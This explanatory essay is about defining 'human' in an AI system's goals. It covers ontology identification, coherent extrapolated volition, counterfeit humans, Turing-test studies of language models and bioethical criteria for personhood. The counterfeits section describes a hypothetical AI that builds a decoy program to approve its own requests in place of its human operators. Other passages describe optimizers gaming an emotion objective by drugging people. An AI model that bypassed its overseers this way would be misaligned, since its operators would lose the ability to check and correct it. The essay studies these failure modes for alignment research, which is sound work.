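# Defining humans by behaviour or mental function, and the counterfeits such definitions admit

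## Why an AI's goal may need a definition of "human"

A behavioural or functional definition of "human" classifies a thing by what it does or by its mental capacities, regardless of what it is made of or where it came from. Such definitions matter in AI safety because many of the goals that people might give a powerful AI system mention humans, such as protecting them, obeying them or finding out what they want. The system pursues such a goal using its world model, which is its internal representation of what exists and how those things behave. Either the designers or a training process must determine which things in that model count as human. A definition that is too broad includes counterfeits, which are things that satisfy the definition but are not what its author meant by a human.

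People state goals in terms such as "money" or "flourishing humans". Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an AI's world model may contain nothing labelled with those terms. They use "ontology identification" for the task of finding a goal's terms inside the model.

The usual illustration involves diamond rather than people. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They know atomic physics, so they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial model and counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Then the system learns nuclear physics. Its new model is built from protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool finds nothing to count, and the system becomes indifferent between all the outcomes it considers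 likely. Its behaviour now depends on the tiny remaining probability that it lives in a universe where carbon atoms are fundamental. Soares credits the problem to de Blanc (2011), who in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* also considered defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same however its model of physics changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the outside world.

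"Human" is safer than "diamond" in one respect, because a discovery about quarks would hardly disturb a model that represents people at the level of people. Soares suggests that goals probably belong at such higher levels. But the diamond programmers have a precise rule to recover (a nucleus with six protons is carbon), and "human" has no such rule. Once a model represents people as bodies run by brains, and brains as collections of functions, it can also represent a brain with some functions missing, or the same functions running on a computer, and the everyday meaning of "human" doesn't settle whether either counts.

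Even if a capable system understands what people mean by "human", as present-day language models mostly do, it will not necessarily pursue what they intend. Soares compares this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. Something must tie the goal to the right concept, and labelled examples will leave gaps. Soares imagines a system that asks its operators about wind in the first week and elevation in the second, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the operators have lost interest. Whatever the system has learned by then serves as its definition, even though nobody wrote it down. Asking questions also requires a definition, because the system must be able to tell who its operators are.

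### Coherent extrapolated volition

The meaning of "human" is unusually important in a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should start from what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had matured together for longer and were closer to the people they would like to be. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. In the full procedure he pictured, the AI would model individual minds in as much detail as it needed, work out how their wishes would change under these improvements, and act where the results strongly agreed.

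Before an AI can extrapolate people's volition, it needs to know which minds to model. Yudkowsky jokes that a programmer could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. The process would still produce an answer. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans alive today and let the extrapolated majority decide later whether to include chimpanzees. The AI would still need an initial list of humans, and some cases are hard. Yudkowsky argues against granting each person a separate wish by pointing to infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what most others would call rescue if the AI extrapolated each of them alone. A test of adult mental capacities would also fail to identify these people as human.

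*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of CEV on the alignment theory reference site Arbital, proposes extrapolating the volition of "currently existing humans". It includes all of them partly for diplomatic reasons. People who expect to disagree about what an AI should do can still agree in advance to extrapolate everyone's volition, while those left off a narrower list have little reason to accept it. Arbital advises against CEV as the goal of a first advanced AI and recommends a system with a limited task instead, but the description of that task may still contain the word "human". Soares opens with a system meant to clear cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human, and he notes that the stated goal does not rule out kidnapping test subjects.

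### Three jobs for one definition

A definition of "human" in an AI's goal can determine whose values the system learns, whom it serves or counts, and whom it must not harm. The same wrong definition fails differently in each of these roles.

If a definition of "human" determines whose values an AI learns, a person it wrongly excludes has no say in what the AI does. She may still fare well if the people it includes care about her. Arbital makes this argument about animals. It says that most people would gain little from hurting them once a superintelligence had provided for everyone, so a small minority that strongly objects should be enough to protect them, without any animal taking part. Wrongly including even a few non-humans can do more damage. A 2023 note on the same page credits Thomas Cederborg with a case in which participants bargain over the future, and a random draw makes one of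 them dictator if they fail to agree. One per cent of them sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A one per cent chance of hell then weighs as much as heaven (0.01 × 100 = 1), so this small group can demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm. Cederborg's case concerns malicious people, but non-humans with such preferences would have the same leverage if the definition included them. That leverage depends on the random draw, and Yudkowsky considers the case sufficient reason to reject the draw as a starting point for bargaining.

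The number of beings that meet the definition matters more when the definition determines whom the system serves, for instance by giving each human an equal share. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software minds could multiply as fast as their hardware allows. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. Under an equal-shares rule that includes digital minds, the share left for humans shrinks towards zero as those minds multiply.

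Whether that is a mistake depends on what the minds are like. Shulman and Bostrom think that failing to respect beings with real interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They add that an exact copy might be a new person or a further instance of the old one, so even the number of people is unsettled. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that current human norms would not always suit digital minds. Equal shares per person may be one norm that would not.

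If an AI has a rule against harming humans, a definition that leaves someone out is usually worse than one that includes too much. The excluded person loses all protection, whereas counting a shop mannequin as human only makes the system go around it. But including too much can also cause problems. Yudkowsky discusses the worry that an AI might model people in such detail that the model itself becomes a person, and he concedes that banning such models could bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting. Even with a correct definition, the rule can still be a bad one. He cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect humans from pain and distress without regard for their liberty.

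A designer may therefore want two definitions, a strict one for learning values and a generous one for avoiding harm. Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether a system should learn the preferences of its operators, of all humans or of all sapient creatures. They also say that their phrase "aligned with human interests" would be more careful if it referred to "sentient beings", because they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of sentient animals or machines.

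### Criteria, pass marks and errors

A criterion is a rule C that gives an entity x a score C(x), or in the simplest case a yes or a no. With a pass mark t, x counts as human when C(x) ≥ t. Let H be the set of things the criterion's author meant to count as human. A false admission is an entity outside H with C(x) ≥ t, and a false exclusion is an entity inside H with C(x) < t. Raising the pass mark can only shrink the set of things that pass, so it can remove false admissions but may add false exclusions. If any non-human scores at least as high as some human, no pass mark avoids both errors.

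The author often has only a vague idea of what belongs in the set H. An unclear case is an emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Accepting an emulation is a false admission if the author means biological organisms, but if the author means people with human minds, rejecting it is a false exclusion.

Criteria for being human can be based on behaviour, mental function, physical make-up or origin. A behavioural test measures only how an entity responds to what happens to it. The best known is the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a hidden partner. A functional test checks for mental capacities or internal roles, such as memory, planning or goals. The table gives one simple rule of each kind and some of its errors, assuming the author wants emulations to count as human.

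| What the criterion measures | Example of a rule | A false admission | A false exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It converses so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person | A program that only imitates conversation | A newborn |
| Mental function | It remembers its past, makes plans and has preferences about its future | A software agent with stored memory and a goal | A person with advanced dementia |
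| Physical make-up | Its cells carry a human genome | Skin cells in a laboratory dish | An emulation |
| Origin | It was born to a human mother | A corpse | An emulation |

Definitions based on behaviour or mental function appeal to designers partly because behaviour is easy to observe, whereas checking a genome requires a sample and confirming a birth requires a trustworthy record. Mental functions are harder to observe, but an observer can infer many of them from behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom describe an account on which preferences are simply part of a convenient explanation of goal-directed behaviour, so that one can attribute them to a machine without first settling whether it is conscious.

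Neither kind of test depends on what a thing is made of. A rule about cells or carbon must be reinterpreted whenever the system's world model changes how it represents matter, as in the diamond case. A rule about questions and answers is less vulnerable to such changes, though the system must still decide where the tested thing begins and ends and which physical events count as its answers. Because these tests ignore material, an emulation can also pass them. A designer who thinks people matter for their thoughts and wishes wants this result, but anything else that behaves or functions in the right way can pass too.

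### Recognizing humans and maximizing a score

How much it matters that a test wrongly counts something as human depends on how the test is used. A recognizer sorts things that already exist and were not made to pass the test, such as people, dogs, statues and photographs. Its designers can measure its error rate on a sample of them, and that rate will hold as long as the world stays much the same. An optimizer searches many options and picks those that score highest on its objective. If its objective is the test score, or the number of things that pass, its options include objects that no one has ever built or put in a sample. The highest-scoring option then tends to be extreme and unintended, which is known as edge instantiation.

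Soares illustrates the difference with a suggestion that Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard wanted to train a simple system to recognize positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that acts to bring about many such emotions. The simple system might do well as a recognizer, since almost everything human-shaped that has ever looked happy was a person roughly two metres tall. But Soares argues that using its output as an objective would lead mostly to vast numbers of easily made animatronics that mimic happiness, because the goal contains no information about size or moral worth. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

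The obvious repair is to require that the emotions come from actual humans. Soares objects that the system would still maximize a count, using the easiest means left, such as drugging people or manipulating the pleasure centres of their brains. The repair also makes the criterion for "human" part of the objective, so the system's search for ways to exploit the emotion recognizer now extends to that criterion. This argument assumes an idealized maximizer, and how far it applies to a real system depends on how hard the system searches and what it can build. Soares calls systems that optimize less hard a promising line of research.

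### Hollow, cheap and decoy counterfeits

A hollow counterfeit passes the test but lacks the inner properties, such as experience or values of its own, that were the reason for singling out humans. Soares and Fallenstein describe how one could arise by accident. Suppose a training set labels many observations of happy humans "good" and many of needlessly suffering humans "bad". The simplest generalization from this data may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are valuable, which would include an animatronic with a fixed smile.

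A counterfeit can pass a test for being human with fewer resources than a human needs, because it leaves out everything the test does not check. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI to attend to "Social Entities" and get a solar system full of tiny agents that interact by pushing billiard balls around.

An entity can be both hollow and cheap, like the animatronic, or only one of the two. An android that experiences nothing and costs more to run than a person costs to feed is hollow but not cheap. Shulman and Bostrom mention digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind might be very cheap to keep content, but it would still have a preference of its own.

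A decoy is a counterfeit that someone, or the AI itself, makes or places so that the test finds it instead of the real humans. A counterfeit that behaves like a human only while it is tested is also a decoy. Suppose a system must get a human's approval before it acts. It writes a program that passes the test and approves the system's requests, then connects it to the approval terminal. The real operators are unharmed and still at their desks, but the system no longer consults them. One decoy is enough, so limiting how many new entities the system may create would give little protection.

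## Conversation as the test of being human

The Turing test began as a party game about telling a man from a woman. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he used the game to replace it with a question that an experiment could answer.

The game has three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C asks them questions and receives typewritten answers, so that their voices don't reveal which is which. A tries to mislead C. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. At the end C says which of the two is the woman. Turing then puts a machine in A's place and asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. If C mistakes the man for the woman in 40 per cent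 of games, for instance, the machine must also mislead C in 40 per cent to meet Turing's criterion.

Scholars disagree about whether Turing's machine has to pass as a woman or as a human, and *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) describes both readings. The one that could serve as a definition of "human" is the version most people now call the Turing test, in which the machine poses as a human, the other player answers as herself, and the judge knows that one of the two is a machine.

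People often confuse Turing's criterion with a prediction he makes later in the paper. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, the time limit and the percentage can be adjusted, and Turing fixed them only for his prediction. A machine that misled the interrogator in 30 per cent of games would fulfil the prediction, but it would fail the criterion if the man misled the interrogator in 40 per cent.

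Turing did not offer the imitation game as a definition of "human", and he had trouble separating humans from machines himself. When he specified which machines could play, he wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He noticed that engineers might one day grow a person from a single skin cell, and in the end he admitted only digital computers. The organizers therefore know which player is human independently of the game, and they can check the judge's verdict against that knowledge. A designer who uses the game as the criterion for being human has nothing to check the verdict against.

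### Settings that change the result

In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and picks the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, expect the three-party test to be harder for machines. The judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

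A drawback of using the three-party test as a definition is that the judge can never find that both players are human, or that neither is. Hayes and Ford objected in 1995 that half the human population would fail, because the judge must always call one player a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that losing the game shows nothing about a person's intelligence. That is a good answer for a test of thinking, but if the verdict decides who counts as human, a person who loses the game does not count as human.

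The choice of judges matters too. Pantsar recounts that Turing said in a 1952 radio interview that they should not be experts about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more weight to many long games with skilled participants than to one short game with inexpert ones. Skilled judges seem best for keeping counterfeits out, but whether something counted as human would then depend partly on who was available to examine it.

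The hidden human also needs instructions, but commentators have paid little attention to them. Hill asks in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* whether this person may lie, refuse personal questions or sulk, and whether he or she can win or lose. She argues that if the answers differ from one test to the next, nobody is conducting a proper test. The answers also affect how many real people fail, since someone with no reason to convince the judge may well come across as a machine.

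Finally, someone has to choose the pass mark. Some organizers require a machine to mislead judges in 30 per cent of tests, a figure taken from Turing's prediction. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, a machine passes unless judges pick it as the human significantly less than half the time, the rate expected from guessing. A two-party test can also require that judges call the machine human as often as they call real people human, which is closer to Turing's criterion.

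### French's seagulls

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where the only flying animals are Nordic seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, but moving through the air would include a pebble, staying up would include a balloon, and having wings and feathers would include a penguin. They settle for a test in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks a candidate machine. They may run any experiment they like but see only the screens, and they certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which. Bullets and soap bubbles fail the test, but so do helicopters, bats and albatrosses, which do fly. French concludes that the test detects flying as a Nordic seagull does it, and that Turing's game likewise detects human intelligence and not intelligence in general.

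French supports this with questions that draw on unconscious associations. Before the game, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, or pens as weapons. She then asks both players the same questions and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could give humanlike ratings. Even a being just like us but with eyes on its knees would experience bicycles, trousers and crowded hallways differently, and its answers would reveal this.

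French meant this as a criticism, and it is reasonable if the aim is to detect thinking. A test of being human, however, should exclude things that think in some other way. If French is right, the game does this, because even a brilliant machine would fail unless its associations matched those of people.

A test this strict also rejects some humans. French assumes that the judge, the human player and the people in the poll all share a culture, and he suspects that perhaps only gulls from the philosophers' own island would pass the seagull test. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that at least one of its authors considers "Flugly" an entirely inappropriate name for a teddy bear, so that author would have looked like the machine on that question.

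The test also excludes machines only if they cannot acquire human associations without living a human life. French maintained this in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), arguing that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of ourselves could pass. Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a disembodied computer could answer such questions. His program looked for words that occur together in 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple examples, and argued that a clever interrogator could expose a machine that answered many such questions correctly. Today's language models learn from far more than counts of neighbouring words. Their training text comes from people who have ridden bicycles and named teddy bears, and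 it may give the models many of the same associations second-hand.

### Early results with one partner

In 2023 Jannai and colleagues reported on *Human or Not?*, an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model. According to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of games against a bot. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, put the figure for games against a bot at 62 per cent. They also criticize the design because players had no clear instructions and some answered as they thought an AI would, so a person mistaken for a machine may have been trying to look like one.

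Jones and Bergen also ran two-party tests before their three-party study. In one, as Wellyanto and colleagues report, judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of its games with the most successful prompt, and called real human participants human in 66 per cent of theirs. In another, GPT-4 reached 54 per cent. The 49.7 per cent result meets two of the usual pass marks, since it is well above the 30 per cent in Turing's prediction and almost exactly what guessing would produce. But GPT-4 failed by comparison with people, because judges were not merely guessing and said "human" more often when they were talking to one.

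### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

For the 2025 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge exchanged messages with a human and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median game length was eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

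Two of the systems, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each played under two sets of instructions. The short version contained an instruction to convince the judge that they were human and background such as recent news. The longer version added a persona, which in the Prolific study was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages, never ends a sentence with a full stop and does not pretend to know much. GPT-4o played only without the persona. The sixth contestant was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the judges could recognize a weak imitation.

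| System | Chosen as the human by Prolific workers | By students | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

With the persona, judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real human significantly more often than chance. Prolific workers did the same with Llama, while students chose it at about the rate of chance. Without the persona, both models fell significantly below chance with the students. The persona, a single page of instructions, doubled GPT-4.5's score. To find out whether a conversational test can exclude a model, testers have to give the model the best instructions available, because its score with plain ones can be much lower.

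The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they said something bizarre to see how the other player would react, or tried a stock trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, but few did either. A player's ignorance was one of the better signs that the player was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures likeness to humans rather than intelligence, as French had said it would. His prediction that only something with a human life could pass did not hold for five minutes of small talk, though these judges did not have a list of polled ratings.

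ELIZA's 23 per cent shows that judges were not simply guessing, but nearly a quarter of them still picked a program with no understanding of the conversation over a person. Some did so because ELIZA seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were looking for behaviour that didn't fit their idea of a chatbot, which a crude program can show as easily as a person can. Rahimov and colleagues see these errors as a sign that the experiment was a poor test. They object that participants switched between the roles of judge and witness, got no bonus for a correct answer and became less accurate as the rounds went on.

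The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, which is also odd as evidence that people cannot tell it from a human. If they had noticed no difference, they would have chosen each player about half the time. Instead, they responded to real differences and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Longer tests and better incentives

Rahimov and colleagues compared an easy test with a more demanding one. In the easy test, people chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI. In the demanding one, they chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI side by side, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus if they correctly identified which was which. The hidden human earned the same bonus, so the two people worked together against the AI.

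With a persona prompt, 44 per cent of judges recognized the AI in the easy test and 71 per cent in the demanding one. Without the persona, the figures were 68 and 93 per cent.

The setting seems to matter a great deal, but these numbers come from only about 30 to 40 judges per condition, and the two tests differ in too many ways to tell which change helped. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, is also much smaller than GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues cite two other three-party studies with high detection rates. In Temtsin and colleagues' study, conversations had no time limit and judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. In Restrepo Echavarría's, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations of about seven minutes. Both studies used older models than GPT-4.5, so the longer conversations may not explain the difference.

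A more recent model did better in a slower test. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own persona prompt. They expected the model to fail, because it had probably been trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were too unsure to be counted as right or wrong.

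Even in the long games, judges asked only about five questions each. With 36 verdicts, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The reasons they gave are more informative. In 23 of their question-by-question assessments, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two of these and wrong in 15. In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable way to expose an outsider.

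Those earlier games tested whether someone could pass as a member of a particular group, and even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen therefore think the Turing test measures how credibly someone can pass as a member of a social world. If they are right, judges who use it to define "human" may reject people whose background differs from their own. Testing for membership can also expose machines. In a test among rock climbers, a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

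Longer exposure does not always help people recognise a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to distinguish real group discussions from ones generated by language models. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant overall effect. Pantsar proposes a much longer test, in which a machine joins an existing community whose members do not know about the test. It passes if they still cannot identify it as a computer after enough interactions. This would give judges much more evidence, but it could not quickly establish whether a stranger is human.

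### Moving the pass mark

In a three-party test, every wrong choice accepts a machine as human and rejects a person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, so the rates of false admission and false exclusion were both 73 per cent.

One could instead score each player by the share of judges who choose that player over many games, and set a pass mark. On the averages from Jones and Bergen's study, both the human and GPT-4.5 would pass if the mark were 27 per cent or less. Only GPT-4.5 would pass if it were above 27 and up to 73 per cent, and neither would pass if it were higher, so the human could not pass without the machine also passing. The human's score also depends on the opponent. People facing ELIZA won 77 per cent of their games, so a person could gain or lose human status because the organizers had changed the machine.

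In a two-party test each entity gets its own verdict, so changing the pass mark can exclude fewer humans at the expense of admitting more machines, or the reverse. In the earlier results, a judge said "human" to 66 per cent of humans and 49.7 per cent of the time to GPT-4. A rule that one judge must say "human" therefore excludes 34 per cent of the people and admits GPT-4 about half the time. If three judges examine each entity independently, with the same chances, and one "human" verdict is enough to pass, the rule excludes only about 4 per cent of humans (0.34³) but admits GPT-4 about 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.503³).

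| Rule | Humans excluded | GPT-4 admitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three judges says "human" | 4% | 87% |
| At least two of three say "human" | 27% | 50% |
| All three say "human" | 71% | 12% |

The lenient rule could provide a broad definition of humans, which suits a ban on harming them. The strict rule would suit learning values from humans, except that it would leave out the values of seven people in ten.

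More judges can reduce both errors at once. With 100 independent judges and a pass mark of 58 votes, the test would exclude roughly 4 per cent of humans and admit GPT-4 roughly 6 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that every human has the same 66 per cent chance of being judged human by each judge. Some people probably come across as machines to most judges, and a larger panel would reject them more reliably. Adding judges also reduces both errors only if humans score higher than the machine on average. If the machine scores higher, as GPT-4.5 did in the three-party test, a larger panel makes the wrong result more likely.

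All these figures come from people who could read, type and agree to take part. A newborn, or someone who has lost the use of language after a stroke, would type nothing. If judges answer "machine" when the screen is empty, the test can count these people as human only if the pass mark is zero, and then it would count everything else as human too.

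## Mental capacities and formal measures of agency as the test

A functional test could still admit people who can't type or speak, because it looks for mental capacities and treats conversation as only one sign of them. Many lists of such capacities come from medical ethics. In the 1970s, philosophers and theologians who disagreed about abortion and life support tried to say what makes someone a person. *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature* (Macklin, 1983) sorts their answers by how strict they are. A fertilized egg can meet a "low standard". Under a "high standard", nobody qualifies before birth, and usually not until the age of a few months or a year. Those who proposed high standards wanted to know who has a right to life. That is close to the question of whom an AI must not harm, so a designer could borrow their lists almost unchanged.

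### Fletcher's indicators of humanhood

The American ethicist Joseph Fletcher wanted to give doctors a profile of the human that they could apply to patients. His *Indicators of Humanhood* (1972) contains fifteen positive propositions and five negative ones. Macklin reprints the headings from a 1979 version. The positive ones are minimum intelligence, self-awareness, self-control, a sense of time, a sense of the future, a sense of the past, the capability to relate to others, concern for others, communication, control of existence, curiosity, changeability, a balance of rationality and feeling, idiosyncrasy (an identity of one's own) and neocortical function (activity in the outer layer of the brain). The negative ones are that man is not "anti-artificial", not essentially parental, not essentially sexual, not a bundle of rights and not a worshipper. These mostly rule out further requirements,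 so a person can fit the profile without having children or worshipping a god.

Fletcher gave numerical thresholds only for intelligence. On the Stanford-Binet test, where the average score is 100, he considered anyone below 40 "questionably a person" and anyone below 20 not a person. Macklin quotes his conclusion that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities "are not human". Fletcher did not make clear what this would permit others to do to them.

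Hauerwas (1973), in *The Retarded and the Criteria for the Human*, treated people with intellectual disabilities as the test case for any such list. He thought a criterion was morally suspect if it justified giving them less than human care. He also doubted that doctors could use Fletcher's profile, because it doesn't separate necessary conditions from sufficient ones. He suspected that if a proper balance of reason and feeling is necessary, some of us are in constant danger of losing our status as humans. It is also unclear what a doctor could observe that would show that a patient has self-control. An intelligence score is easier to obtain, but Hauerwas pointed out that even psychologists were unsure what the test measures. An AI given this list would have precise instructions for its most doubtful item and would have to interpret the others itself.

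In 1972 Fletcher already regarded neocortical function as the "cardinal indicator", on which all the other indicators depend. In 1974 he answered his critics with a shorter list. According to Ware (2015), the list had four "contenders" for the essential human trait (neocortical function, self-consciousness, the ability to relate to others, and happiness), and Fletcher treated neocortical function as indispensable.

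A test based on neocortical function alone would be much simpler but would make different errors. All mammals have a neocortex, so a mouse would pass. An emulation would fail unless a simulated cortex counts. The test would also no longer be purely functional, because it names a body part, and it would still need a threshold for how much function is enough. Hauerwas observed that the loss of neocortical function could mean anything from the absence of measurable electrical activity in the brain to the beginnings of senility.

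### Warren's five traits and Dennett's six conditions

Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, distinguished two meanings of "human". In the genetic sense, it means a member of our species. In the moral sense, it means a full member of the moral community, which she also calls a person. She imagined a space traveller who meets utterly unfamiliar creatures and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. Their genes would not help him, so she suggested that he look for five traits:

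1. consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
2. reasoning, in the sense of a developed capacity to solve new and relatively complex problems
3. self-motivated activity, relatively independent of genetic and direct external control
4. the capacity to communicate about indefinitely many topics
5. self-concepts and self-awareness

On Warren's account, a being does not need all five traits to be a person. She thought that the first two might well be sufficient and that the first three quite probably are. She was certain only that a being with none of them is not a person. Another version of her argument, which Oxford University Press summarizes for students, lists six traits, none of them strictly necessary: sentience, emotionality, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency.

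Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) sets out six connected conditions. Persons are rational, others can ascribe mental states to them, and others take the attitude of treating them as persons. Persons can also return that attitude, communicate in language, and are conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious. The first three conditions depend on one another, and together they are necessary for returning the attitude. Being able to return it is necessary for language, and language is necessary for the special consciousness.

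The first three conditions exclude very little. Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A chess computer qualifies, since the best way to beat it is to assume that it wants to win. A potted ivy that "seeks" the light also qualifies, though barely. The fourth condition, which Dennett interprets as the capacity to have beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others, accounts for most of the exclusions.

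It is hard to tell from behaviour whether something meets this condition. One of Dennett's correspondents was sitting in a chair that a dog wanted. The dog scratched at the front door as if to go out, and when he got up to open it, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have intended him to form a false belief. But she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door, without any idea what he believes. Dennett thought that a new trick, such as growling suspiciously at the window, would be better evidence than one she had probably used before.

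The third condition causes a different problem for an AI's definition. It makes being a person depend partly on how others treat you, so the result can depend on who is classifying. A system that never treated its operators as persons could conclude that they fail the condition. Dennett worried that "person" might be only an honorific, like "chic", which belongs to those who can get themselves considered chic by others who consider themselves chic.

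### Which humans fail

Warren's list is the easiest of the three to apply. The entries below are still rough, because she gave no scoring method and admitted that precise behavioural tests for her traits would be hard to write.

| Trait | Healthy adult | Newborn | Advanced dementia | Permanent coma | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness, including pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
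| Reasoning about new problems | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Self-motivated activity | Yes | Barely | Partly | No | Yes |
| Communication on any topic | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Self-awareness | Yes | No | Uncertain | No | Probably |

No threshold on this list includes all four humans and excludes the chimpanzee. If the rule requires the first three traits, the adult and the chimpanzee pass and the other three humans fail. If it requires all five, only the adult passes. The newborn and the person with dementia can pass if consciousness alone is enough, but then many animals pass too. Warren remarked that even a newborn guppy seems able to feel pain. The patient in a permanent coma fails any rule that requires at least one trait.

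The coma case also shows that "having a capacity" needs a definition. A sleeping adult isn't reasoning or communicating, so the list must count capacities that someone has but is not using. A patient who will wake from a coma next week is more like the sleeper than like a patient who will never wake. But the two patients may look alike today, so classifying them requires a prognosis.

Warren accepted some of these results. She held that people with no appreciable mental capacity, and patients who have permanently lost consciousness, are human beings but not persons, and that sufficiently self-aware robots would be persons. Dennett observed that society already denies personhood, or important parts of it, to infants, people with severe intellectual disabilities and people whom psychiatrists declare insane. Both were looking for criteria for personhood rather than for membership of the human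 species, so a designer who borrows such a list to define "human" in the ordinary sense gets a different category from the one intended.

The newborn troubled Warren more than the coma patient did. In a 1982 postscript she wrote that killing an infant is almost never justified in a society like hers, because newborns are very close to being persons, other people want to adopt them, and most people would rather pay for their care than let them die. Macklin noticed that the reasons about adoption and public feeling, which Warren had also given earlier, concern adults' wishes rather than the baby's interests. An infant excluded by an AI's definition of humans would also depend on such wishes, as animals do under coherent extrapolated volition. Warren later argued in *The Moral Significance of Birth* that birth can affect moral rights, which would help the newborn, although birth is not a mental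 capacity.

### Potential capacities and membership of a kind

A definition can include newborns by counting the capacities a being will develop as well as those it has. Macklin reports that John Noonan and Eike-Henner Kluge accepted this "potentiality principle", while Fletcher, Warren, Michael Tooley and Baruch Brody rejected it.

Counting future mental capacities as well as present ones would include only some of the excluded humans. It would still leave out a person with advanced dementia or a patient in a permanent coma, because neither will be able to reason in the future. A rule that also counted past capacities would include them, but it would include the dead too unless it also required being alive. It would still exclude someone who has had a very severe intellectual disability since birth.

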